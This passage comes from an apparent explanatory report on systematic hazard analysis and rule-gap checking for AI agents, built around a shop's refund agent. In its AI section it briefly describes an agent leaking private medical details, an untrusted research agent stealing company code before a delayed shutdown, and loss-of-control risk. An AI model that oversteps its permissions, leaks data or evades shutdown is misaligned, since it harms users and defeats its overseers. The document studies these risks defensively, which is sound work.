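| Agent | Issues refunds; changes delivery addresses | Order records and customers' messages |
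| Returns desk | Marks items as returned | The parcels |
| Payment system | Transfers money | Confirmation from the bank |

Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing the structure can make some flaws obvious, and two are visible here. The bank's confirmation goes to the payment system but not to the agent, so when a customer writes that the money hasn't arrived, the agent can't check the claim. The agent and the supervisor can also both refund the same order, and the supervisor's manual payments may never appear in the record the agent reads.

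The structure shows who can give a command without implying that anyone will obey it. This makes it suitable for AI agents, which can break the rules that managers write.

### Testing each action in four ways

A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller (1) fails to give it when it is needed, (2) gives it when it causes a hazard, (3) gives it too early, too late or out of order, or (4) stops it too soon or continues it too long. The fourth applies only to actions with a duration, such as braking.

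An entry must also include the circumstances that make the action unsafe, because an action that is always unsafe should not be in the design. For example, the shop can write a rule from "the agent issues a refund on an order that the shop has already refunded", but not from "the agent issues a refund".

| | Issue refund | Change delivery address |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The customer has returned the item in time, and the agent does not pay (unpaid claim) | The buyer reports a mistake before dispatch, and the agent does not correct it (wrong address) |
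| Given when unsafe | The shop has already refunded the order (overpayment). The customer has returned one of two items, and the agent refunds both (overpayment). The customer asks for the money on a new card, which belongs to someone else (wrong account) | Someone other than the buyer asks for the change (wrong address) |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before the returns desk has opened the parcel, which turns out to be empty (overpayment). The agent pays after the customer's bank has already reversed the charge (overpayment) | The agent changes the record after the courier has collected the parcel, which goes to the old address (wrong address) |
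| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply, because a refund is a single command | The agent leaves a holiday address in place for later orders (wrong address) |

Turning these entries round gives five rules that the shop lacks:

- Before paying, add up all earlier refunds and bank reversals on the order. Never let the total exceed the price of the items returned.
- Pay only to the card or account that the buyer used for the purchase. If the customer asks for another one, pass the request to a supervisor.
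- Pay only after the returns desk has opened the parcel and recorded its contents.
- Change an address if the buyer confirms the change through contact details already on the order and the courier has not collected the parcel. Otherwise, leave the address alone and tell the person who asked.
- Apply a new address only to the order that the buyer names.

The rule about totals would have stopped the second £150 payment for the coat. It also covers partial returns and bank reversals, which no one would have noticed from the original incident.

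The new-card rule passes the request to a supervisor. A thief who has broken into a customer's account can ask for the refund on their own card, but a flat ban would leave honest customers who have closed accounts or lost cards with unpaid claims. The supervisor's decision is a new control action, so it needs the same four tests. For example, a supervisor might approve a new card without checking whose it is.

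Some new rules create hazards of their own. If the returns desk falls three weeks behind, the rule about opening parcels delays every refund, so the shop would also need a time limit. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to revise earlier steps as they learn more.

### Finding the causes

The analyst then asks why each unsafe action might happen. Dobbe lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. The refund agent had the power to pay, but its goal did not cover totals and it could not observe the customer's bank account.

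Four causes could lead to a second payment for the same coat:

- The agent believes that the first payment failed, because the customer says so and it receives no bank confirmation.
- Its instructions don't tell it to look for earlier payments.
- The supervisor has already paid by hand, and the order record doesn't show it.
- The agent sends one command, the connection times out, and the payment software sends the command again.

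A new line in the agent's instructions deals with the missing check and, if the agent follows it, the mistaken belief. It can't deal with a payment missing from the record, or with the repeated command, because there the agent made a single, correct decision. For these causes, the shop has to put the supervisor's payments in the same record and make the payment system reject repeats. Without this step, the shop might add a rule to the instructions and consider the problem solved.

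Chen and Motet discuss a similar case, in which a greedy customer keeps pressing the buttons of a vending machine before it can deliver a sweet. Their constraint forbids the customer from pressing again until the sweet arrives. That works in a mathematical model, but a shop can't stop customers from writing twice, so the constraint has to apply to the payment.

Analysts should list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may not prevent it. For example, a payment system that rejects repeats may check only for matching transaction numbers, so it would not block a second refund with a new number.

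### What the four tests leave to the analyst

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". The categories do cover every way a command can go wrong, but there is no fixed list of the circumstances in which it can, so an analyst can fill every cell of the shop's table and still not think of a product recall.

For example, refusing a refund to the owner of the dangerous heater belongs under "not given", but nothing in the test prompts the analyst to think of recalls. An analyst who does think of them will notice that the case fits none of the four hazards, because the shop owes the customer nothing under the 30-day rule. In such cases, Leveson and Thomas advise considering whether a hazard is missing from the list. Here the missing hazard is that a customer keeps a dangerous product because the shop won't refund it, and the missing loss is injury. The shop therefore needs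 to exempt recalled products from its 30-day rule.

The analysis therefore depends on what the analysts know about the business. A returns clerk who has handled a recall would probably contribute more than a safety engineer who hasn't. Complaints, refund disputes and records of fraud are also good sources of circumstances to test.

### HAZOP guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for deviations from a system's intended design. A team of five or six analysts from different disciplines usually carries it out under a leader, according to *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017). For each step or flow in the design, the team applies a set of guide words, typically "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". It then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation.

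If the intention is to pay £150 to the buyer's card, "more" suggests a second payment, "part of" a refund for only one of two returned items, and "other than" a different card. "Reverse" suggests charging the buyer another £150, a case missing from the table above. An analyst using STPA should have caught this case too, because Leveson and Thomas say to check for amounts that are too large, too small or in the wrong direction, but the guide words make it harder to forget.

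HAZOP suits a settled design with definite steps and quantities, such as the parameters that an agent sends to a payment tool. It is weaker when the intended behavior is itself harmful, because it looks for deviations from the design. It may miss an agent's refusal to refund the heater, since the refusal follows the shop's design. STPA is a better choice when the design is still open, when several people and programs can affect the same thing, or when the agent could cause harm while working as intended. The two methods are easy to combine, since an analyst can use STPA to find the dangerous actions and then apply HAZOP's guide words to their parameters.

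### Trials against older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed and teach STPA, and they support the claim by citing presentations at STPA workshops. The results of two published comparisons are more mixed.

Both papers compare STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects upwards. One also compares it with fault tree analysis (FTA), in which analysts start from an accident and work down through the combinations of events that could cause it.

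In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students in Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. Each group then agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

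| Method | Average share of requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall, which normally means the share a group found of all the requirements it could have found. But the three averages add up to exactly 100%, which would happen if the researchers had divided the length of each list by the combined length of all three, without removing duplicates. If so, the column shows only that the STPA lists were about a third longer than the FMEA lists and nearly twice as long as the FTA lists, not how much any method missed.

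STPA also took longer than FMEA, contrary to the claim that it costs less. Per hour spent, it produced only about 10% more requirements. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with extra time. The experiment's other weaknesses are that the participants were beginners, each method produced only three lists, and the count gives a trivial requirement the same weight as one that prevents a crash.

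Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a system that warns drivers of a collision and then brakes automatically. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA, of which 13 matched. About eight came from FMEA alone and nine from STPA alone, so STPA does not always find everything that FMEA does.

The comparison covers only one system and very few analysts. Sulaman did the STPA analysis for an earlier paper, and someone else might have produced a different list. Matching the lists also took judgement, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to correspond to two FMEA hazards each. Even so, the results give an organisation good reason to use a second method or analyst rather than rely on STPA alone to find every hazard.

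### Applications to AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI, mostly in worked examples. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply it to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent has tools to list events, change events and send emails. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues. Each step is reasonable on its own, and no attacker is involved.

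Doshi and colleagues start by identifying what the affected people value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information counts as a loss. Coworkers value prompt notice, so a late update does too. From these losses, the researchers derive two requirements: the agent must leave private information out of emails unless the user authorises it, and it must promptly tell everyone invited about a change. They then translate the requirements into conditions on data and tool calls that software outside the agent can check. The software can block an action, require one, allow one without confirmation, or ask the user.

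The researchers tested the idea in a formal model, using a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and send emails. This is good evidence that the rules prevent the leaks the researchers described, but the test didn't cover losses they hadn't thought of. They also didn't compare STPA with another way of finding requirements. The checks depend on correct labels, since software can't block private data that someone has marked as public.

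Their choice of a narrow agent is sensible. They argue that precise safety requirements are difficult to state for a general-purpose agent because it can do so many things. The refund agent has two actions that change anything, which gives eight cells to fill. An agent that can run any command on a computer has no comparable list of actions, so an analyst would first have to restrict what it can do or group its commands by effect.

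Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analyses an imaginary AI company whose staff use an agent of unknown trustworthiness for research. The analysis concentrates on one loss, the theft of the company's code. One control action is the security team's decision to shut the agent down, which could come too late. Mylius traces a possible delay to commercial pressure and to security staff who lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. No instruction to the agent could fix that, but the company could by changing who makes the final decision.

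Mylius compares the results with an existing safety argument for the same scenario and finds several causes that the argument left out. That argument was a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison doesn't show that STPA is better than other careful methods. He says other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and he recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

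Restating a hazard as a constraint doesn't always produce a usable rule. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the danger of people losing control of advanced AI. One of its constraints is that safeguards "must be calibrated to match or exceed the actual capabilities" of the model. This is a reasonable aim, but two people could easily disagree about whether a given safeguard meets it. Somebody still has to turn the constraint into rules specific enough to test.

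### Estimating what the analysis missed

A long list of hazards can still be incomplete. If two analysts work separately on the same system, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch another batch, and see what share is marked.

Suppose one analyst finds 30 hazards and another finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The first analyst found 18 of the second analyst's 24, or 75%. If the first analyst was equally good at finding all the other hazards, the 30 on the first list are 75% of the total, which must therefore be 40. In general:

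N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of hazards on both lists and N is the estimated total. Together the analysts found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards, which leaves about four of the estimated total unfound.

The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. A standard approximation puts the upper end of the 95% range at about 45 hazards in total, so between zero and nine could remain unfound. The estimate also depends on how strictly the lists are matched. If a stricter reader accepts only 16 pairs as the same hazard, the estimated total rises to 45 and the number unfound to seven, while a more generous reader who accepts 20 pairs would get a total of 36 with two unfound. Whoever matches the lists should choose a matching rule before seeing the result.

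With Sulaman and colleagues' figures, the formula gives 21 × 22 / 13, or about 35.5 hazards in the braking system. The two methods found 30 between them, which leaves five or six unfound. This estimate could be too high, because FMEA and STPA direct attention to different kinds of problem. Two analysts looking for different kinds of problem will find few of the same hazards, even if together they find almost all of them.

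### Shared blind spots

Analysts who miss the same hazards cause the opposite error, which is more dangerous because it makes a list look more complete than it is. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning each analyst is as likely to find a hazard the other missed as one the other found. In practice, some hazards are much easier to spot than others. The obvious ones appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

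In the extreme case, the system has 20 more hazards that neither analyst could have found, perhaps because both come from software and neither knows how card fraud works. Their lists would still contain 30 and 24 hazards with 18 in common, so the estimate would still be 40. The true total would be 60, with 24 hazards unfound instead of four. The formula can't account for the extra hazards because it uses only the counts from the two lists. It is safest to treat the result as a minimum, unless the analysts deliberately worked on different parts of the problem.

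Using two AI models as the analysts would be quick and cheap. Mylius expects language models to take on more of the work, since STPA divides it into small, documented steps that people can check. But two models are unlikely to be independent, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. A hazard that few people have written about may be missing from both lists. The models will often be given the same description of the system too, and if it leaves out the supervisor's manual payments, both lists will probably omit them. Ji and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect support for this worry, since all five of their combinations of model and software ignored the scale of possible damage. But they didn't ask the models to list hazards, so the experiment doesn't show how much such lists would overlap.

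Two people can also share a blind spot, especially if they trained together or wrote the agent's rules. It helps to pair people with different experience, such as a fraud investigator and a returns clerk, or to pair a person with an AI model. They should write their lists without seeing each other's.

An organisation can also test the analysts against hazards it already knows about. It could set aside ten past incidents, give the analysts a description of the system as it was before each one, and see how many they identify. If two analysts together find only five of the ten, an estimate of 90% completeness isn't credible. If the analysts are AI models, the incidents should be unpublished, because the models may have been trained on reports of public ones.

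Several runs of the same model are even less independent, and combining them by majority vote can do harm. Voting is useful for removing mistakes that occur in only one run, but in a search for missing rules, a hazard that appears in only one run may be the most valuable entry. All the lists should be merged, and a person should review the unusual items before deleting any.

The software around an AI analyst can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The hazards include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that is emailed before validation errors are fixed. The analysis led to 29 principles for the tool, eight of which govern the software around the model. Organisations that rely on such a tool would benefit from recording at least which model version produced each result and which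 system description it was given.

### Cost and when to stop

The best-known figure for the effort STPA takes comes from Google, where Mylius reports that two engineers spent five months, part-time, on a trial of it for service reliability. They identified defects which, if found at the start, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That would be a very good result for the effort, but Thomas co-wrote the account, and it is easier to link a defect to an incident after the incident has happened.

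Most agents take less work to analyse than a Google service. The refund agent has only two actions to test, so a small team could probably fill in the table and identify the causes in a few days. The effort grows with the number of actions, the number of controllers that can interfere with each other, and the variety of circumstances. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. He also notes that an organisation can start with its worst losses and reuse much of the control structure for similar systems.

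An analyst can never prove that the list is complete. Prokop, for instance, judged that about one in six of the aerospace incidents in her larger collection could not reasonably have been foreseen. But a few checks can show that the analysis is unfinished. Every cell in the table should have an entry or a reason for being empty, and every unsafe action should be linked to a named hazard and a rule or other safeguard. The causes also need checking, which is harder because they aren't laid out in a fixed table. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for writing them, partly so that reviewers can see what is missing.

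Once these checks are complete, the estimate of unfound hazards helps the shop decide whether another analyst is worth the money. In the example, with 36 hazards found and four remaining, a third analyst as good as the first two would probably find two or three more. The shop might reasonably stop if the worst remaining loss is an occasional £150, but a few more days of work are cheap if the agent can empty the refund account overnight. The four unfound hazards may also be worse than average, since being hard to spot doesn't make a hazard less harmful.

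Before deployment, the shop can also limit the damage from hazards that nobody has found. For example, the payment system could cap the agent's refunds at £2,000 a day, which would limit the loss from a repeated request, a stolen account or something that isn't on any list. The cap should be low enough that the shop could afford to lose that amount every day until someone noticed.

The analysis needs updating whenever the agent's powers or surroundings change. If the shop lets the agent issue vouchers, the shop has a new action to test in four ways. The old refund rule may also no longer work, because a customer could receive both a voucher and a refund for the same coat.

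## Checking a written rule set for gaps and contradictions

Hazard analysis starts from losses and depends on people who know the business. An organisation can also check the rules themselves for situations where they give no answer or more than one. Some of these checks are simple enough for a program to run in minutes, but they cover only what the rules already mention. *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* calls a specification "internally complete" if it contains the answer to every question its contents raise. A rule set can meet that standard and still lack a rule that would have prevented a serious loss.

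### Questions about every input

Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991), in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, drew up criteria for finding errors in the requirements of control software. They treat a program as a machine that is always in one of several states and may change state when an input arrives. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, explains that a robust specification must meet three conditions:

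- Every state has a defined response to every possible input.
- The conditions for leaving a state cover every possibility between them.
- Every state has a defined response if no input arrives within a given time.

Other criteria cover limits on values, the age of data, and behaviour during startup and shutdown. According to Leveson, most accidents happen at those times or when a system changes operating mode, especially when it leaves normal operation. The original list had 26 criteria and had grown to about 60 by 2000.

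Lutz, who studied the Voyager and Galileo errors, translated the criteria into plain English. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues' *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, in her translation, has 16 questions. Six of them expose gaps in the refund agent's rules:

| Question | Gap in the refund rules |
|---|---|
| Is there a response if an expected input doesn't arrive? | The order system is down, and the agent has no instruction to wait, refuse or pass the request on |
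| Is there a response if an input arrives when it shouldn't? | The customer asks for a refund before the shop has delivered the parcel |
| How long do data remain valid? | The agent looked up the order yesterday, and a supervisor has since paid by hand |
| Can the software produce output faster than the recipient can handle it? | The agent passes on 300 requests in a morning, and the supervisor can review 40 |
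| Does the software use all the data it receives? | The order record lists earlier refunds, and no rule uses them |
| Does feedback show whether each output had its intended effect? | The bank's confirmation never reaches the agent |

The questions about unused data and feedback both lead to the double refund, although neither mentions refunds. They also produce false alarms. An order record contains the colour of the coat and the name of the courier, which the shop has good reason to ignore when it decides on a refund. Somebody still has to judge which unused fields matter.

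The check for valid data also covers the earliest time at which the software will accept an input. Mars Polar Lander's software specification set no such limit for the touchdown sensors, because the engineers had left out the clause about height. A reviewer who checked each input for this limit would have had a good chance of noticing the omission.

Lutz compared the checklist with the causes of safety-related errors found in spacecraft testing. Leveson counts trials on American and Japanese spacecraft as support for the criteria, because they detected important information that specifications commonly omit. But comparisons with known errors tend to make a checklist look more effective than it is, because the person making the comparison already knows the cause and only has to find a question that fits it. A team using the checklist in advance has to ask the right question about the right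 input, among hundreds of combinations, and recognise a bad answer.

A trial on a system still under development is more informative. Lutz, Helmer and colleagues, in *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family*, applied an extended list of 46 questions to the requirements for a family of cockpit displays. They used 28 of the questions on one component and five on another, and found 34 issues:

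- 11 led to updated requirements or descriptions of the product family.
- 9 were open questions that the developers still had to settle. For example, no requirement said that an icon should reappear once an error had cleared.
- 8 already had answers in other documents or in the design.
- 6 came from the analysts' own mistakes.

About 60% of the issues were therefore real or possible gaps. That is a good result for questions that need no special software, though the count doesn't show how many of the gaps were dangerous. The count also includes issues the analysts noticed while drawing informal models of the displays, before they asked the questions.

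Lutz and colleagues note that the checklist doesn't directly address the system's operating environment. In Zave and Jackson's terms, it covers the specification (S) but not most of the domain knowledge (K). It can prompt the shop to ask what happens when the bank's confirmation is missing, but not whether customers tend to write twice.

### Two tests that a program can run

Some of the criteria are precise enough to check automatically if engineers write the requirements as tables. Two notations designed for this are Software Cost Reduction (SCR), which engineers have used for military aircraft and nuclear plants, and the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML), which Leveson's team developed while specifying an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

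Suppose a table lists conditions c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, each leading to a different action. The all-cases test asks whether at least one condition always holds:

c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ = true

The no-conflict test asks whether any two conditions can hold at once. For every pair, the following must be true:

cᵢ ∧ cⱼ = false

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A failure of the all-cases test points to a missing rule, and a failure of the no-conflict test points to an unclear one. The all-cases test is called Coverage in SCR, but a rule set that passes may still cover few hazards, because the test does not check whether the answers are correct.

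In *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996) ran both tests on the requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft. A team of computer scientists and a team of engineers who maintained the software had already reviewed the document carefully.

The program reported 19 errors in 36 tables that set output values. Seventeen of the errors were real, and all of those were missing cases. Nine occurred because the tables covered only two of one variable's three possible values. Another three occurred because an early version of the document divided steering into three phases, a later version divided it into four, and nobody had updated all the tables.

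The program then checked 700 rows describing how the software moves between modes, this time only for conflicts, and found 57. In one, the same event could switch the aircraft's navigation to either of two modes. The researchers think a few of the 57 were false alarms, because the conflicting conditions could never occur together in flight. The two experiments together took 245 seconds of computing time.

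Heitmeyer and colleagues convincingly explain why the reviewers had missed gaps but no conflicts in the first group of tables. A reader can spot a conflict from the table alone, but spotting a gap requires knowing every value a variable can take, and that information was elsewhere in the document or missing altogether.

RSML's checking program produced similar results on TCAS II, a system that warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The program checked large parts of the specification and, as Heitmeyer and colleagues report, found errors that an extensive manual review had missed. One concerned the sensitivity level, which determines how early the system warns the pilot. According to a lecture slide, *Deterministic transitions*, the same conditions allowed the system to move from level 4 to either level 2 or level 5. This ambiguity is serious because TCAS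 II doesn't tell pilots to climb or descend at level 2. A separate team later found the same conflict in that version of the specification using another method.

When two rules conflict, a conventional program will usually resolve the conflict the same way every time. An AI agent interprets its rules again for each request, so it may resolve the same conflict differently for two customers on the same day.

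### The refund rules as a table

The shop's first three rules depend on three yes/no conditions, which make eight possible cases. The data-protection rule doesn't affect who gets a refund, so it isn't in the table.

| Delivered within 30 days | Item returned | £200 or less | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Refund |
| Yes | Yes | No | **Conflict:** refund, or pass to supervisor |
| Yes | No | Yes | **No answer** |
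| Yes | No | No | Pass to supervisor |
| No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| No | Yes | No | **Conflict:** refuse, or pass to supervisor |
| No | No | Yes | Refuse |
| No | No | No | **Conflict:** refuse, or pass to supervisor |

Four cases have one answer, three have two conflicting answers, and one has none. A program can find the gap without listing the rows. Let W stand for "within 30 days", R for "returned" and S for "£200 or less", with ¬ meaning "not". The rules apply when W ∧ R, when ¬W and when ¬S. The cases left over are:

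¬[(W ∧ R) ∨ ¬W ∨ ¬S] = W ∧ ¬R ∧ S

In this case, a customer received a £150 coat last week, still has it and wants a refund. The rules require the agent to refund an order if the customer has returned the item, but they don't cover a customer who hasn't. A sensible agent would ask for the coat back first, but one instructed to be very helpful might issue the refund without asking for it.

Some of the conflicts are easy to resolve. If the order is recent, the customer has returned the item and the price is above £200, almost anyone would treat the supervisor rule as an exception to the refund rule. Late orders above £200 are harder. The shop may want the agent to refuse a refund and save the supervisor's time, or it may want a person to speak to a customer who has spent £900.

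The answer depends on whether "any refund above £200" means any request or only a refund that the shop would otherwise pay. On the narrower reading, all three conflicts disappear once the supervisor rule counts as an exception. But then no rule covers the expensive item that the customer hasn't returned, which adds a second gap. The shop has to decide which reading it intends, because the table doesn't show which is correct.

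Suppose the shop rewrites the rules as follows:

1. If the shop delivered the order more than 30 days ago, refuse.
2. If it delivered the order within 30 days and the customer hasn't returned the item, ask for the item and don't pay.
3. If it delivered the order within 30 days, the customer has returned the item and the price is £200 or less, refund it.
4. If it delivered the order within 30 days, the customer has returned the item and the price is above £200, pass the request to a supervisor.

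Exactly one rule now applies in each of the eight cases, so the set passes both tests.

Real policies have more conditions, and each yes/no condition doubles the number of cases. Ten produce 1,024, which is too many to read through but easy for a program to check. Many conditions aren't really yes/no. The "returned" field might have a third value for parcels in transit, and the table would hide it, just as the A-7 document hid the third value of its variable. An order that arrives in two parcels can be both inside and outside the 30 days. Before running the tests, the shop should list every value that each field can take.

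### What the table leaves out

Under the rewritten rules, a customer who asked twice would still get two refunds for the coat. The three conditions don't include whether the coat was already refunded, so the second request falls in the same row as the first and gets the same answer.

The tests still pass after the condition is added. The table then has 16 rows, but no rule depends on earlier refunds, so each original case appears twice with the same answer. For a recent £150 order that the customer has returned and the shop has already refunded, the rules give a single clear answer, "refund", which is wrong. The extra column helps a human reader, who will probably notice the mistake on reaching that row.

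*PolicyBank* (2026), a paper on agents that learn to interpret their policies, defines a policy gap as a disagreement between the written policy and the required policy about at least one action in at least one state. The two mechanical tests check only the written policy and can't compare it with a requirement that nobody has supplied. A wrong rule, such as one that denies a refund for a recalled heater, therefore passes as easily as a right one.

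A tidy table may even make omissions harder to see. Leveson describes experiments in which people given an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people given none, because they relied on the description as if it were complete. In one experiment with fault-tree diagrams, experts overlooked what the diagrams left out, though they could have been expected to know it. Analysts would be wise to list the hazards before they see the table.

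### Rules that never apply

Engineers use formal verification to prove that a system's design satisfies a written property in every possible run. They have learned to distrust some successful proofs, because a property can be vacuously true, meaning that it holds only because it never applies. For example, if a shop sells nothing above £200, its agent satisfies the supervisor rule perfectly without ever having to follow it.

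The standard check is to replace the rule's conclusion with something impossible. For example, "if a refund is above £200, pass it to a supervisor" becomes "if a refund is above £200, do something that can't be done". If the system still satisfies the altered rule, the condition never arose, so satisfying the original rule gave no evidence of how the system handles refunds above £200.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books business trips. One rule forbids flights on any route that a distance check has shown to be under 500 km. An agent that never checks the distance can't break this rule, so the company also needs a rule that requires the check before any booking. But an agent that checks the distance and then stops has kept both rules, and the employee has no ticket. *MENTOR* adds a third rule, which requires the agent to make a successful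 booking before it finishes.

The same problem can arise in a test even when a rule is useful in practice. If none of an evaluator's 200 test requests involves an order above £200, the agent gets full marks on the supervisor rule without having to apply it. The evaluator can fix this by counting how many test cases triggered each rule and adding cases for any rule with a count near zero.

### Changes that no rule forbids

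The opposite check starts from the system's behaviour. Engineers take a design that satisfies its specification, make one small change to it, called a mutation, and test it against the specification again. If the changed design still satisfies the specification, no property covers the part they changed. The specification's mutation coverage is the share of mutations that violate it.

For the refund agent, we can start with one that pays each valid refund once, to the right card, and alter its behaviour in one respect at a time. Checked against the original four rules, the results are:

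| Changed behaviour | Does a rule forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Pays for orders that the shop delivered 45 days ago | Yes |
| Pays £250 without asking the supervisor | Yes |
| Mentions another customer's address in its reply | Yes |
| Pays before the customer has returned the item | No, unless "if" means "only if" |
| Pays every refund twice | No |
| Pays to a card that the customer didn't use for the purchase | No |

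Unlike the decision table, this method can find the double refund without anyone first thinking of it. A program can take each action the agent can perform and repeat it, omit it, delay it or change one of its parameters. Repeating an action is one of the most obvious changes to try, and repeating a refund produces the double refund.

A surviving change may be harmless. If an agent writes "Dear customer" instead of "Hello", that change will survive too, but nobody needs a rule against it. A person has to review the surviving changes and decide which ones could cause a loss. A list of those is far more useful than the percentage of changes detected, which means little by itself because it depends largely on which changes someone chose to test.

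The method can also reveal weaknesses in a test. Anand and colleagues found that SOP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that follow company procedures, didn't check the details an agent enters when it uses a tool, so it accepted some runs in which those details were wrong. An evaluator could have discovered this beforehand by altering the details in a correct run and seeing whether the score changed.

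*ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' use of tools against executable rules. The paper presents the rules as an executable specification, "not as a proof that the policy is complete". For future work, it recommends testing whether each rule gets used, running mutation tests, and using scenarios from people who didn't write the rules.

### When AI models disagree about a rule

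Most agents get their rules in ordinary language, which these programs can't read. One alternative is to give the same situation to several AI models and see whether they reach the same decision. If they don't, the rule may have more than one reasonable reading.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) looks for gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents that AI companies write to govern their models' behaviour. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to put one value ahead of another, and collected responses from 12 leading models. They found principles that contradicted each other, passages open to several interpretations, and guidance too coarse to separate good responses from poor ones. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, they violated the specification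 at 5 to 13 times the usual rate.

That ratio is weaker evidence of faulty rules than it seems. If two models choose opposite actions and the specification allows only one, at least one model has violated it, so disagreement would go together with violations even if every rule were clear. Models from different companies may also disagree simply because they were trained differently. Comparing models with the same specification is a fairer test, and *Mind the Gap* (2026), a later paper on how models express preferences, notes that Zhang and colleagues found specification failures among those models too.

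Disagreement between models works well for choosing which passages a person should read first. A policy owner can't review 300,000 scenarios but can review the 50 on which the models split most evenly. Agreement doesn't show that a rule is free of problems, however. If every model would pay for the coat a second time, this method won't reveal the missing rule.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its audit first checks each clause of a policy for more than one defensible reading, then examines records of what agents did. In one airline policy, agents disagree about whether a customer can make an unchangeable flight changeable by upgrading the cabin first. A benchmark that accepts only one answer would mark every agent that chose the other as having failed.

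The audit found gaps in both an airline policy and a retail policy, but only the airline scores suffered. The paper attributes this to the airline policy being too complicated for the agent's tools to enforce, which let ambiguous rules lead to errors. In the retail tasks, the tools apparently blocked the questionable actions, just as a payment system that rejects repeat payments would stop the refund agent from making one that its rules allowed. This explanation is plausible, but two policies are too few to confirm it.

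The same paper criticises the usual repair, which is to correct the individual test questions that people have complained about. This leaves the ambiguous clause in the policy, where it produces new conflicts in other tasks. The shop would make the same mistake if it told its agent how to handle one customer's two-parcel order but left the 30-day rule unchanged.

### Turning a manual into checkable rules

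An AI model can also translate a manual into a form that a program can check. MENTOR, the system behind the business-travel example, does this with three model-based agents. A translator turns the manual into logical formulas. An evaluator reads the same manual and generates sequences of actions, labelling each as compliant or not. A conventional program then applies the formulas to these sequences and reports any results that differ from the labels. The translator can revise its formulas or dispute a label, and an orchestrator resolves any remaining disagreements by consulting the manual. The process repeats until the formulas and labels agree or a fixed number of rounds is reached.

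Before the agent's tool calls run, software checks them against the finished rules. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the software blocks the booking, quotes the relevant line of the manual and suggests the distance check. A solver can also catch some contradictions by testing whether several restrictions on the same action can all hold at once.

Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five of five attempts. On banking tasks, the small open model Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76%. On retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 21% to 40%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 23% to 26%, which is within the margin of error. The large gains for some models reflect better adherence to the manual, but they don't show whether the manual itself was good.

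The translation loses several things:

- **Certainty about meaning.** The researchers acknowledge that agreement between the formulas and the test cases doesn't prove that the formulas capture every requirement. They used Claude Opus 5 for the whole translation loop, so a misreading by the translator could easily recur in the test cases.
- **Visible ambiguity.** When a rule has two readings, the formula has to adopt one. The agent then behaves consistently, but the people who own the policy may never learn that there was a choice.
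- **Anything the agent says.** MENTOR controls only the use of tools. The shop's rule against revealing another customer's data would apply to a database search but not to a sentence in a reply.
- **A purely mechanical check.** Another model has to convert requests and free-text results into facts, such as whether a traveller has an urgent reason, and it can make mistakes.

Most importantly, the manual's gaps remain because the translator and the evaluator both work from the same text and have no reason to think of a situation it doesn't mention.

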